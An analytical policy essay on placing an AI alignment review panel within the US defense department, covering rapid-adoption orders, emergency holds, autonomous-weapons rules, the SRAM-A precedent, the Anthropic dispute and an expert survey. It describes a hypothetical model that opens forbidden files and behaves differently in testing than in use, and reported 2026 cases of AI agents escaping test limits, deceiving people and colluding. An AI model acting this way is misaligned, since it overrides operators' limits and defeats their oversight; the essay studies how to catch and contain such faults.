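The strongest argument against this placement is that the CDAO would review its own deployments. Stanley runs GenAI.mil, chairs the team that will assess it, and reports to Feinberg and Michael every month on how fast AI is spreading. Under the January 2026 strategy, the department will base future funding mainly on measures of usage and effect on missions, and the CDAO sets those measures. Restricting a model would lower its usage and weaken the case for funding it.

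The conflict extends to the safety staff. CDAO officials told the GAO that the Responsible AI Division's job was to speed up adoption by building trust through assessment and monitoring, while also "streamlining policy/regulatory barriers". Those aims can support each other, since people will use a system they have reason to trust, but they conflict when an assessment gives people a reason to distrust the system.

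Stanley has not said how he would respond to a finding about a single model. In September he urged the United States to resist a general slowdown in AI development, which he called "unilateral disarmament". He might well oppose a national pause and still switch off a faulty model.

Supporters of an inside panel can point out that reviewers outside the office see too little. The GAO's audit, for example, took 25 months, and its survey of ten projects closed in August 2025, about four months before GenAI.mil opened. The auditors updated their descriptions of the projects through March 2026, but the answers about risks and monitoring date from before the department made AI available to everyone. A panel that worked at that speed would be writing about models the department had already replaced.

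The office arguably also wants the same thing as the panel. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Oliverio that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". A model that opens the wrong files is a bad product, and the people who run the platform will have to deal with the complaints.

The case for placing the panel inside the CDAO concerns what it can see, and the case against concerns who receives its findings. Both have merit, so the panel could have desks and data access at the CDAO while another office appointed and paid its members and received its reports. Hegseth's order already allows the CDAO to release data to any cleared user with a valid purpose, whoever employs them.

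The order's seven-day deadline, however, applies only when another office refuses the CDAO. If the CDAO refused an outside panel, nobody would have to explain the refusal to Michael. A panel housed elsewhere would need its own written right to the logs, preferably with the same deadline.

The law already provides one outside check by requiring the framework to include procedures for using other federal agencies' assessments. If another agency had tested the same model and found the same fault, Stanley would have a harder time treating the panel's finding as one group's opinion.

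### The sample warning inside the CDAO

Suppose the panel works for Stanley early in 2027, and a few offices with a total of 300 users are trying a new model. The trial is below the threshold in section 1533, so no law requires an assessment before more people use the model. The panel has Stanley's permission to study trials like this one. If it could study only what he assigned, it might be working on something else.

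The panel would notice the problem sooner here than in any other placement. It could read the platform's logs on the day it became suspicious, replay the odd cases and run the same tasks on the other companies' models. If it wanted incident reports from a command, Stanley could ask for them and the seven days would start. Within a few weeks the panel might know how often the model opened forbidden files and whether clearer instructions stopped it, while in the other placements it could still be negotiating for the logs.

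The finding would then go to Stanley. His office runs GenAI.mil, so he could probably take away the model's access to files and tools there the same day. He would have no more power than Michael, though, over agents that the services had paid for themselves. He would also have to explain a drop in usage to Michael and Feinberg in the next monthly report, while trying to meet Hegseth's 30-day deadline for new models.

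If the panel did not persuade Stanley, its warning might go no further. Michael would see figures on speed and usage, but no rule would require Stanley to send him the panel's finding. The panel could approach officials on the section 1533 team, some of whom work for the commands and might have seen the same fault, but Stanley leads that team too. Congress might not hear of the finding either, because the briefing on the framework, due by July 1, 2027 if the team finishes on time, has to cover only the department's progress in carrying out the law.

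Stanley could end the panel by ordering no more work from it, and Michael could end it through his yearly review of the CDAO. It could also lapse, as the council nearly did, because the staff who arranged its meetings had more urgent work.

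## What the rapid-adoption policy does to a warning

Wherever the department housed the panel, the officials receiving its warnings would already be under written orders to move quickly. Hegseth gave most of those orders on January 9, 2026, in the six-page AI strategy that the Department of War sent to senior leaders, combatant commanders and agency directors. He told officials what to report each month, what to look for in a purchase and which rules they could drop. He did not forbid them to act on a warning, but he gave no instructions for what to do when someone finds a fault in a model about to go into use.

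### The orders officials already have

Hegseth built the strategy around seven "pace-setting projects". One is GenAI.mil, and another, Agent Network, develops AI agents for work that runs from planning a campaign to carrying out the "kill chain", the steps between finding a target and striking it. Each project must show its progress to Feinberg and Michael every month. Every service, command and agency also had to name at least three projects to follow close behind, which the CDAO ranks by speed and impact. In Federal News Network's *CDAO's Andrew Mapes on accelerating AI adoption departmentwide* (2026), Andy Mapes, the CDAO's deputy, called the priority on applied AI and his office's move under Michael "strong signals to the department".

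An official would fall in the CDAO's ranking for pausing a model but would lose nothing for setting aside a warning unless something later went wrong.

Hegseth told the CDAO to make delivery within 30 days a primary criterion when it buys models, so a company that can't deliver that fast may lose a contract. But an official can hold back one faulty model without breaking the rule, as long as the company could have delivered on time. I don't expect many officials to rely on that reading, because Hegseth wrote in the same paragraph that the department "must have the latest and greatest AI models deployed". He did not make reliability a primary criterion. The only other one he named is a model's "objectivity", by which he meant freedom from ideological tuning.

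Hegseth also listed testing, evaluation and certification, along with contracting and hiring, among the "blockers" he wanted removed. He told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". Michael's Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute, but Hegseth gave it no power to add requirements.

Finally, he ordered the acquisition undersecretary to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by July 8. Some companies had reserved the right to refuse certain military uses, and the department's dispute with Anthropic was about such limits. The new terms do little to affect the sample warning directly, since a model that opens forbidden files is faulty even when its task is lawful. But the panel may get less information, because a company with no say over how the department uses its model has less reason to ask about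 that use, and so may learn less about faults that appear only in military work.

### What "imperfect alignment" means

Under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define "alignment", but if he meant AI alignment, he answered the panel's main question before the panel existed.

In a large bureaucracy, "alignment" often means that offices agree before anybody acts. Hegseth used related words in roughly that sense twice in the same strategy, calling it "aligned with" the President's AI action plan and telling the CDAO to make sure existing guidance "aligns with" his orders. His speech at SpaceX that month also supports this reading. NPR quoted him complaining about "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years" and then saying that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts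 of imperfect alignment".

On the other side, the sentence comes from a strategy about AI, just before a paragraph about AI models. By 2026, "alignment" was the usual name of a research field. "Risks" is also an odd word for the drawbacks of poor coordination. Basumallik and colleagues took the line as a preview of how the department would balance speed against security. Section 1513 of the 2026 defense authorization act requires the department to weigh the downsides of slowing AI down against the benefit of reducing security risks when it sets security rules for AI contractors.

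The speech seems to slightly favor the coordination reading, in which Hegseth was objecting to slow committees. That does not help the panel much, because the objection would also apply to a group of outside scientists who want three more weeks with the logs. In the other reading, he accepted some misalignment in exchange for speed. An official who wanted to deploy a model could quote the sentence under either reading.

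That official would be reading too much into Hegseth's statement, which compared two general risks. Accepting imperfect models in general is different from accepting a known fault in a particular one. Hegseth could remove the ambiguity with one sentence in the panel's charter, and the panel's founders should ask him for it.

### The department's case for speed

The department has serious reasons to hurry. Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee on April 30 that AI lets American forces respond faster in everything from watching for threats to choosing targets, and that the military must keep that advantage. *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* (Washington Examiner, 2026) connects his argument to a Chinese military parade and the war with Iran. The New York Times reported that autonomous drones in the parade alarmed the Pentagon, which concluded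 that it was behind. The Washington Post reported that the Maven Smart System and Anthropic's Claude model suggested hundreds of targets in the war and sped up the campaign.

Support for faster access extends beyond the administration. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who now works at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the Examiner that the department's access to commercial models was "long overdue".

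Speed can also help safety. Hegseth wrote that frontier models are becoming "more robust every day". If he is right, holding back a new model leaves people using an older one with more known weaknesses. He also wants operators to try new tools early and report back within days. The sample warning depends on that kind of use. If the department tested every model for a year before anyone used it, the panel would have no logs in which to find the fault.

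These arguments support quick trials better than quick deployment to everyone. Forty users in one command could produce the unusual cases the panel needs, whereas a rollout to up to three million people would add much more exposure to risk along with the extra data. Hegseth also didn't estimate how much harm another month's wait would do. The harm is surely greater for a targeting system in wartime than for a tool that drafts personnel forms, but the same 30 days applies to both.

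### A warning that arrives one day late

The example below adds dates to the sample warning. It assumes the panel works for the steering committee, which must meet at least once every three months.

| Day | Date in 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | March 3 | A company releases the model |
| 19 | March 22 | The steering committee meets |
| 20 | March 23 | The panel raises its warning |
| 30 | April 2 | The department deploys the model |
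| 90 | June 1 | The section 1533 framework for assessing models is due |
| 110 | June 21 | The steering committee meets again |

The committee would first discuss the warning after people had used the model for 80 days. At the pace of GenAI.mil's first five months, users would send about 34 million prompts in that time. If a third of those went to the new model and it overstepped its limits once in every 100,000 prompts, the department would have more than 100 incidents before the meeting. The one-third share and the incident rate are invented, but usage has grown a lot since the spring, so 34 million prompts is probably too low.

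Over the same three months, Feinberg and Michael would receive about three reports on how fast AI was spreading, and the Barrier Removal Board would meet about three times. The same company or another one might well release a newer model before June 21. The committee could then be discussing a model that the department was already replacing, without knowing whether the replacement had the same fault.

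The timing in the example is close to the worst case. A warning that arrived at a random time would wait about six weeks on average. The quarterly schedule is also only a minimum, so Feinberg and the vice chairman could call a meeting on March 24, and Feinberg could restrict the model without any meeting. But no rule would require either step, and the people asking for an exception would be part-time advisers.

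### An emergency channel

The department could give warnings the same seven-day deadline that the strategy sets for offices that refuse a CDAO data request. The panel would send its finding to the CDAO and Feinberg on the same day, and the CDAO would have seven days to act on it or explain to Feinberg in writing why not. In the example, the explanation would arrive by March 30, three days before deployment.

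A deadline for replies would not be enough if the panel sent its warning as late as day 25, because the answer would be due on day 32, when the model was already in use. The channel therefore needs a short hold that starts automatically with the warning. The CDAO could release the model on schedule for answering questions but withhold its access to files and tools for 14 days. The hold would then end unless Feinberg extended it. A limit of one hold per finding would prevent the panel from blocking a model indefinitely by repeating the same warning.

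The panel could not impose the hold itself, because a federal advisory committee may only advise unless a statute or the President gives it more power. A standing order from Feinberg or Hegseth, or a law, would have to impose the hold whenever the panel files a certain kind of warning.

Someone also has to define that kind of warning, and a definition based on what a model did would cause fewer arguments than one based on why. A Senate bill, S. 4656, has wording that could help. In the text Congress published, "materially concerning model behavior" includes deceptive behavior and the evasion of safeguards. The panel would add to that list any access to files or tools that operators had put off limits, since logs can show it directly.

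One anonymous source told Vincent in November that several senior roles in the CDAO were vacant. If the warning went to a vacant post, the seven-day deadline would pass without an answer, so the order should name a second official to take over in that case.

### Whether the waiver power could override it

If Hegseth or Feinberg created the hold by memo, the Barrier Removal Board could probably waive it, because the board's power covers "non-statutory requirements", including rules in department memos. Michael, who set up the board, also oversees the office that would be waiting to deploy the model. Feinberg could still order a hold on a particular model, and it would be strange for a board run by his subordinate to cancel his direct order. But that would again require persuading him within days.

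The board could not waive a hold that Congress wrote into law. It also could not waive the duty to have a section 1533 framework, but the CDAO's team chooses most of the tests in that framework, so an official could argue that the board may waive any one test. Congress would therefore have to put the hold itself in the statute, including its length and which official may lift it.

A compromise would let officials override the hold but require them to report it. Under section 1061 of the 2026 authorization act, the department must notify the defense committees in writing within 30 days when it waives its directive on autonomous weapons. The notice must be unclassified, though it may have a classified annex, and it must give the reason for the waiver and how long it should last. If the same rule covered the panel's holds and an official overrode one on March 30, the committees would hear by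 April 29, which is 53 days before the steering committee's next meeting.

Basumallik and colleagues found a gap in section 1061 that a new rule should avoid. Congress gets no further notice when a waiver lasts longer than the department predicted, so an open-ended waiver could continue for years unnoticed.

### The President's memorandum

The panel could cite a stronger text than anything in Hegseth's strategy. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which is newer than the strategy and comes from a higher authority. Hegseth must update the department's relevant policies to match it.

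Much of NSPM-11 reinforces the strategy. Trump blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and ordered agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay". But he also ordered them to ensure that every AI technology they adopt is designed to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and he defined all four terms.

The President defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues given objectives, which is the same thing as alignment. Controllability means being able to monitor what a system does and correct it when necessary. The model in the sample warning appears to fail both tests, because it breaks its operators' limits and its test results misrepresent how it behaves in use. The panel could avoid the word "alignment", which has negative associations from Hegseth's sentence, and report that the model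 does not meet the President's standard for steerability.

NSPM-11 could help the panel in other ways. Trump told agencies to prioritize research on these four qualities. He also gave Hegseth, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. That period ended on October 3. Finally, he ordered the creation of an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of experts from outside government, from which the panel could draw members.

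The orders about control are much weaker than the orders about speed. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) promises both, but only speed has a monthly report. Nobody has to count how often a model turned out not to be steerable. The phrase "designed to be" also lets an official point to a company's design documents as evidence. Trump's memorandum defines "AI incident response", but its public text doesn't assign it to anyone. The classified annex he also ordered might.

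The policy requires agencies to ensure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable or materially change a system that troops depend on. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* points out that a company therefore cannot pull its model from military use on its own, even if it has safety concerns. If the developer found the forbidden-files fault before the panel did, it could only report the fault and ask permission to fix it. The emergency channel should take developers' reports too.

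The same provision helps the panel. A company that can't change a model without approval can't replace it a week after the panel has tested it, so the results should still apply to the model people are using.

### The directive on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 is the department's best-known rule for making officials stop and review a system that acts on its own. Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary, issued the original in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Kathleen Hicks approved the current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which took effect on January 25, 2023.

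Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, whom Basumallik and colleagues cite, explains that this requires a person to assess the surroundings and decide to use the weapon, which may then operate by itself.

The review process separates the people who develop a weapon from the people who approve its use. The policy undersecretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs approve a weapon both before development and before fielding. Michael is the third approver before development, and the acquisition undersecretary is the third before fielding. Nothing comparable exists for GenAI.mil, where Michael oversees both the work and the deployment.

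General-purpose models fall outside the directive, but the boundary is disputed. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that the department should treat a software kill chain as a weapon system, which could bring projects such as Agent Network under the review. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* asks only for clearer definitions, because people routinely confuse semi-autonomous weapons, operator-supervised systems and "agentic warfare".

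In NSPM-11, Trump gave Hegseth 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and told him to review it every year after that. As of early December, the latest public version was still the 2023 text. Congress might know more, because a 2023 law requires the department to brief the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive. The department has not publicly explained the delay, which may simply reflect a careful revision.

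Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, feared the opposite. In a letter to Hegseth a week after Trump signed the memorandum, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would limit the risks if a rapid update shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to use their own judgment. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) described officials as hurrying to meet the deadline at the time.

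Meanwhile the department has gone ahead with autonomous weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on a November 30 memo that sets dates for a new four-star command for drones and robotics. The plan is to send Trump a nominee for commander by January 7 and to reach an initial operating capability by October 1, 2027. None of the dates Vincent listed is for revising the directive, so the new command may start work under rules that the President has already ordered Hegseth to change.

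Congress could settle some of this in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2027. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a Senate committee text that would write the directive's review process into law and put it beyond the Barrier Removal Board's waiver power. Operators would need a way to intervene in or stop a weapon's actions. The committee also wants a repository of system failures, unintended behavior and near misses, which is close to the set of incident reports an alignment panel would most want to read.

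The committee urged the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons. It also gave the job of checking how these systems perform in realistic conditions to the test director's office, whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds. The House version would give Hegseth a year to update the policy and would require procedures to identify the people responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending the use of force. The Senate bill has stalled, so none of this is certain.

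### Loss of control as a failure of command

These texts suggest a way to explain the panel's subject to officers who have no interest in AI safety. To an operator, loss of control means that a system has stopped following orders and the commander can't stop it. Trump defined the chain of command as a succession of "individuals" through whom authority and control pass. An AI system is not in that chain, so one that ignores its limits is exercising power nobody gave it.

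A single agent that opened the wrong files on one network would be enough to support this argument, whatever the chance of catastrophe. Commanders also have a personal stake, because NSPM-11 keeps them accountable for lawful use as AI capabilities change. They therefore have good reason to want to know if a model behaves differently when inspectors are watching. Hegseth told Senator Jacky Rosen in April that "humans make decisions", and a panel that found a model acting against its operators' instructions would have found an exception to that.

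The argument also changes the purpose of a pause. Officials who hear "slow down" think about China and the monthly figures. A request to keep a model away from the files until its operators can control it sounds more like ordinary discipline, and it fits the narrow hold described above.

Much of this year's debate about command has been about companies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that NSPM-11 places accountability inside the military chain of command and not with outside regulators. Many observers read the memo's contract provisions as a reply to Anthropic. An official could use the memo's language on accountability to remove a company's safeguards, arguing that software should do whatever a commander lawfully orders. That official might see outside scientists who ask for a delay as another group trying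 to come between commanders and their tools.

The comparison with a disobedient soldier is also partly misleading. An army can punish one soldier and retrain the rest, but many units use the same model, so a fault that one unit discovers is probably present in every copy. Investigators can check a soldier's account against what witnesses saw, while a model's account of its reasons may be no more reliable than its test results.

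Some dangers arise even when a model obeys its orders. An officer who approves hundreds of suggested targets with a few seconds for each is still formally in command, and the model has done what it was told. The *Singapore Consensus* counts people passively ceding control as loss of control, but a panel that spoke only about models disobeying orders would have no way to raise this problem.

Accountability after the fact is different from knowing about a problem in time. The panel's finding would go up the chain of command through the officials who approved the model and who report its usage every month. A commander who took the finding seriously could restrict the model in one unit, but only someone above those officials could restrict it everywhere.

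## How the department has received safety warnings

The closest historical parallel to the sample warning involves a nuclear missile already in service. Scientists concluded that the missile was less safe than its operators believed. The operators disagreed, and it stayed in service for years.

### The missile on the alert bombers

Late in the Cold War, the Air Force kept some nuclear-armed bombers on alert at their bases. Some carried the SRAM-A, a short-range missile for attacking ground targets. Its warhead lacked a safety system that Sandia National Laboratory, one of the Energy Department's three nuclear weapons laboratories, had developed in 1972.

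That system isolates the parts that set off the warhead behind two electrical switches. One closes only when it receives a code from the operator, and the other only when it senses the motion of a real flight. Engineers were confident that each switch would fail in fewer than one accident in a thousand. If the two fail independently, both would fail in fewer than one accident in a million, the limit the government set in 1968 for a premature nuclear explosion in an accident. The system also has a part that breaks early in a fire and leaves the warhead unable to go off.

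Officials had heard concerns about the SRAM-A missile "on a number of occasions" since 1974, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), the report of a panel of three physicists. The panel did not name the people who first raised them. They feared that a bomber carrying the missile might catch fire during engine-start practice or be hit by another aircraft near the runway. Either accident could scatter plutonium or even cause a nuclear explosion.

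Two earlier review groups had complained about delays in making the stockpile safer. In 1985 a presidential task group under Judge William Clark called it "distressing" that the government had known of technical improvements since 1973 but did not begin modifying weapons until 1984. In 1988 an Energy Department group under Gordon Moe wrote that "attention to safety has waned".

The government followed part of their advice. It created the Nuclear Weapons Council, where senior officials of the two departments consider safety, and later added a weapons safety committee under it. It did not act directly on Clark's request for a presidential directive guaranteeing that both departments would stay responsible for safety, although a 1988 directive reaffirmed that they shared that responsibility. Moe wanted an Energy Department official to chair the council whenever it discussed safety, but in late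 1990 the Defense Department's research director still chaired it.

The directors of the three weapons laboratories had been worried about the SRAM-A missile for more than a year before they spoke publicly. Energy Secretary James Watkins insisted that a safety report to President George H. W. Bush include their concerns, and Bush heard about the problem in January 1990. The military adopted new handling procedures, but the missiles stayed on the bombers.

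On May 23, 1990, the directors told a Senate subcommittee that the Air Force should take the SRAM-A missile off its alert bombers. Their recommendation was unanimous and unplanned, and it seemed to surprise both departments, according to a Washington Post story in the Roanoke Times (1990). An Air Force spokesman replied that the SRAM-A was "a safe weapon system" and that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had approved the new procedures. The Energy Department's undersecretary, John Tuck, thought the government was moving toward the directors' view but wanted to wait for a safety study due in June. On June 8, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney announced that the missile was coming off alert, 16 years after the first recorded concerns.

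The panel connects Cheney's decision to the public disclosure, and the timing supports that. Two slower changes probably helped. Faster computers had let scientists simulate warhead accidents in three dimensions, which showed that some warheads were more likely to detonate accidentally than anyone had estimated. The Cold War was also ending, which made it easier to take missiles off alert. But neither changed much between May 23 and June 8, and the President had known about the problem since January.

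The government could also act quickly on a technical finding, and the panel called its prompt modification of some nuclear artillery shells "exemplary". The SRAM-A shows what can happen when the operator disputes the finding and the fix disrupts daily operations, as in the sample warning. The laboratory directors worked for a different department from the Air Force, and a cabinet secretary was willing to take their case to the President. An alignment panel might lack these advantages.

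### What the Drell panel wanted to change

The House committee's three physicists, Sidney Drell (the panel's chair), John Foster Jr. and Charles Townes, reported in December 1990. They were more interested in how a known hazard could go unattended for so long than in the missile.

This was partly because officials gave priority to producing new weapons and left many older ones unmodified, expecting to replace them soon. The same reasoning would be even more tempting with AI models, since the next version is usually only months away. An official could always say that the next release would fix the fault, and the panel would then have to start again with a model nobody had studied.

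Drell and his colleagues also blamed the chain of command. The Secretary's assistant for atomic energy reported to him through three layers of management, starting with the research director, whose post was a forerunner of Emil Michael's. The department had also made the assistant responsible for chemical and biological matters. The panel wanted to limit the job to nuclear weapons and give its holder direct access to the Secretary.

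They proposed two new bodies:

- Red teams from both departments would challenge the design and handling of every nuclear weapon. Nobody who had helped develop a weapon could serve on its red team. If a team and the designers could not agree, the team could take the dispute as high as the two Secretaries.
- A joint advisory committee of senior civilians and retired officers would report directly to both Secretaries. It would meet about twice a year and whenever an important issue came up, and it would brief Congress annually.

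In their view, the existing safety committee could not do this because its members came from the organizations that developed and operated the weapons and had too many other duties. Both objections apply to the steering committee that Congress created for advanced AI, whose members are busy officials from services that use the models.

The panel's most demanding idea was that, in a dispute, officials should have to show that a weapon was safe and not settle for a "lack of evidence that it is unsafe". Applied to the sample warning, this would require the CDAO to show that the model behaves in daily use as it did in testing, instead of requiring the panel to prove from a handful of logs that it doesn't.

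A strict version of that rule would ban every AI model, because no test can prove that one is reliable. The physicists similarly conceded that nobody could confirm a one-in-a-million risk for every possible accident, and advised finding the largest hazards and designing them out. For AI, a reasonable version would apply only after the panel had found a specific fault. The CDAO would then have to show that it had fixed or contained that fault before restoring the model's access to files.

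Cheney's decision also left part of the SRAM-A problem unsolved, because the missile stayed in the reserve stockpile. The panel objected that crews would have to handle it during a crisis, when accidents are more likely. The government had also gone against earlier advice from Congress. In 1978 the Senate Armed Services Committee "strongly recommended" that all future nuclear weapons use a type of explosive that is much harder to set off by accident. In 1983 the government chose the ordinary kind for the W88 warhead on the Navy's Trident II missile. The safer explosive is heavier, and using it would have meant giving up about 10 percent of the missile's range, one of its eight warheads or some explosive power. By 1990 only a quarter of the stockpile had the safer kind.

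The Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* concluded in 1995 that the government had mostly resolved the Drell panel's concerns, partly by retiring weapons. The retirements make it hard to tell how persuasive the panel was, because many of those weapons would have been retired anyway when the Cold War ended.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The department's best-known conflict over AI this year was about a supplier's terms for selling its model and did not begin with a finding that the model was out of control.

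Anthropic's Claude was the first frontier model on the government's most restricted classified networks, according to Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* (2026). Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still barred two uses, "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Those limits conflicted with the "any lawful use" clause that Hegseth required in his January strategy.

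Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the dates. On February 24 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until February 27 to accept the clause. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day Hegseth publicly labeled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation that usually applies to foreign adversaries, and he made a formal determination on March 3. On March 6 the department's chief information officer ordered offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by September 2. The work was unfinished a week after that deadline.

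Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws, as it explained in its brief to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court (Anthropic, 2026).

| | Federal court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A defense procurement statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252 | A 2018 law on supply-chain security, 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| First ruling | March 26: Judge Rita Lin blocks the designation | April 8: three judges refuse to pause the designation |
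| Main ruling | August 28: Lin rules for Anthropic | September 25: judges rule 2–1 for the department |
| Next step | The government was expected to appeal | October 13: Anthropic asks for a rehearing |

Judges disagreed about the strength of the government's evidence. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the record for the government's actions "slim." In Washington, Judge Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had "ample support" for treating continued use of Claude as a security risk. Judge Henderson dissented.

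The San Francisco ruling changed little in practice. On September 3, Michael wrote that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). He had a legal basis for saying so because the designation under the 2018 law still stood.

In its October petition, Anthropic argued that the majority had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A week later, 17 former officials filed a brief supporting a rehearing. They included former director of national intelligence Avril Haines and former national security advisers Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan. The full court had not ruled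 on the petition by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably take the case.

The dispute shows that the department's leaders can act quickly against a model when they want to. Hegseth punished the company a day after its refusal and accepted that replacing its model would take months of work.

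The episode may also show how the department's leaders use evidence. The former officials argued that the department announced the penalty on social media before writing a formal justification. If they are right, the department decided first and then assembled a record to support its decision. A panel of scientists has influence only if officials look at its evidence before they decide. But two of the three judges in Washington accepted the department's reasons, so this reading is contested.

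The effect on other companies is harder to judge. A supplier that has watched Anthropic lose its military business might hesitate to tell the department that a model is unfit for some task. But reporting a defect is different from refusing a lawful use, and a company that hid a defect would risk much worse trouble later.

The dispute shows almost nothing about how officials would treat a technical finding from scientists with no product to sell. Hegseth could reject a company's limits on commanders and still take seriously evidence that a model ignores limits set by the commanders themselves.

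### The agents that escaped their tests

The incidents of July and August 2026 were much closer to the sample warning. AI models under test broke through the limits their testers had set and took actions against real systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute each published an account. In OpenAI's case, the affected system belonged to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) write in *AI and the Future of National Security* that the incidents showed AI carrying out a hack from start to finish, deceiving people and secretly working with other AI agents.

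Congress and the states responded in public. The leaders of a House subcommittee on cybersecurity asked OpenAI for a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. Advocacy groups asked for a federal investigation. The White House negotiated safety measures with the companies in secret, according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026). Lawmakers criticized the administration's approach as "ad-hoc". In October the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force that Michael helps lead, told companies to report such incidents.

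None of the responses that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list came from the Defense Department. On August 31, less than six weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, the department added ChatGPT to GenAI.mil. This doesn't prove that officials ignored the incident, since they may have asked OpenAI for assurances privately, and the version on GenAI.mil may have differed from the models in the test. But the department did not report any delay caused by the incident. An alignment panel would have been an obvious body to ask whether the department's own agents could do the same thing.

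The panel would also have faced the difficulty that recurs throughout the sample warning. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues ask what instructions the testers gave the models, because a badly worded task can make ordinary behavior look like an escape. They also note that the published accounts varied in detail and rigor. A cleared panel could at least have insisted on seeing the instructions, while outside researchers had only what each company chose to publish.

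### What officials told a survey

The best evidence of how national security officials see the risk is a survey that the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, published in September 2026. The survey had support from the Future of Life Institute, which published a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

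The researchers invited 350 people, and 111 completed the survey between April 30 and July 15, including 16 who answered in interviews. Each person could receive $150. About 87 percent had worked for the US government or still did, with a median of ten years' service. Of those, 47 percent, or roughly 45 people, had served in the Defense Department.

The main question was how likely it is that AI "operates outside human control" within ten years. The median answer was 33 percent, and 87 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or higher. The middle half of the answers ranged from 15 to 75 percent.

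The phrase could mean several things, which may explain some of the spread in the answers. One respondent might have pictured a single agent that its operators could not stop for an hour, and another a permanent loss of control over AI in general. By the looser meaning, the summer incidents arguably settled the question within weeks. Tkeshelashvili said in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* that all of them took place after the survey had closed, and that she was sure they would have influenced the results.

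Respondents gave much lower odds for disasters of a specified size. About a quarter saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. Most put it between 1 and 5 percent. A majority put the chance of human extinction within 50 years below 1 percent.

Another widely quoted result is weaker than it sounds. In the foreword, Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the CDAO's predecessor, and Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive, write that a majority of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable. That majority is 61 percent of the 56 people who gave concrete answers to both questions, or about 34 people, fewer than a third of the sample. It includes the 16 percent whose estimate fell in the same range as their limit, so only 45 percent put the risk in a higher range.

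The survey is more directly useful on what would happen after a warning. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that respondents were "clear" that no institution has a mechanism for acting on a sign of lost control. This claim has no percentage because it comes from optional written comments, where only some people raised the point. In the cybersecurity section, respondents considered whether operators could detect an AI agent that had exceeded its limits, intervene and restore safe behavior. Almost half of those who answered said this depends entirely on how people build and run the system, and 26 percent thought it would be difficult or impossible.

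Officials who worry about control of AI also worry about responding too slowly. When asked to name the biggest gaps in defending against AI threats, 59 percent chose speed of response, the most common answer. One wrote that "we are fighting the war of 2023 still". Their top concern about military uses was that AI would speed up decisions beyond what human commanders can handle. A panel could expect a fair hearing from such officials if its advice was quick and specific, but probably not if it asked them to wait for a year of research.

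The survey's main limit is its sample. The researchers recruited through their professional contacts and asked participants to suggest others, which they acknowledge probably attracted people who already care about AI risk. The published results also do not separate current officials from former ones, who do not decide which models go onto GenAI.mil. The survey therefore supports the modest conclusion that many experienced people in this field would not find an alignment warning strange. It does not measure the views of Hegseth, Feinberg or Michael, who would have to act on one.

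### Congress as a second audience

The SRAM-A came off alert after scientists spoke to senators. Much of this year's legislation would give Congress or the department more to work with. Several of the bills grew out of the Anthropic dispute. Senators Kirsten Gillibrand and Elissa Slotkin and a bipartisan group in the House each proposed putting limits like Anthropic's into law.

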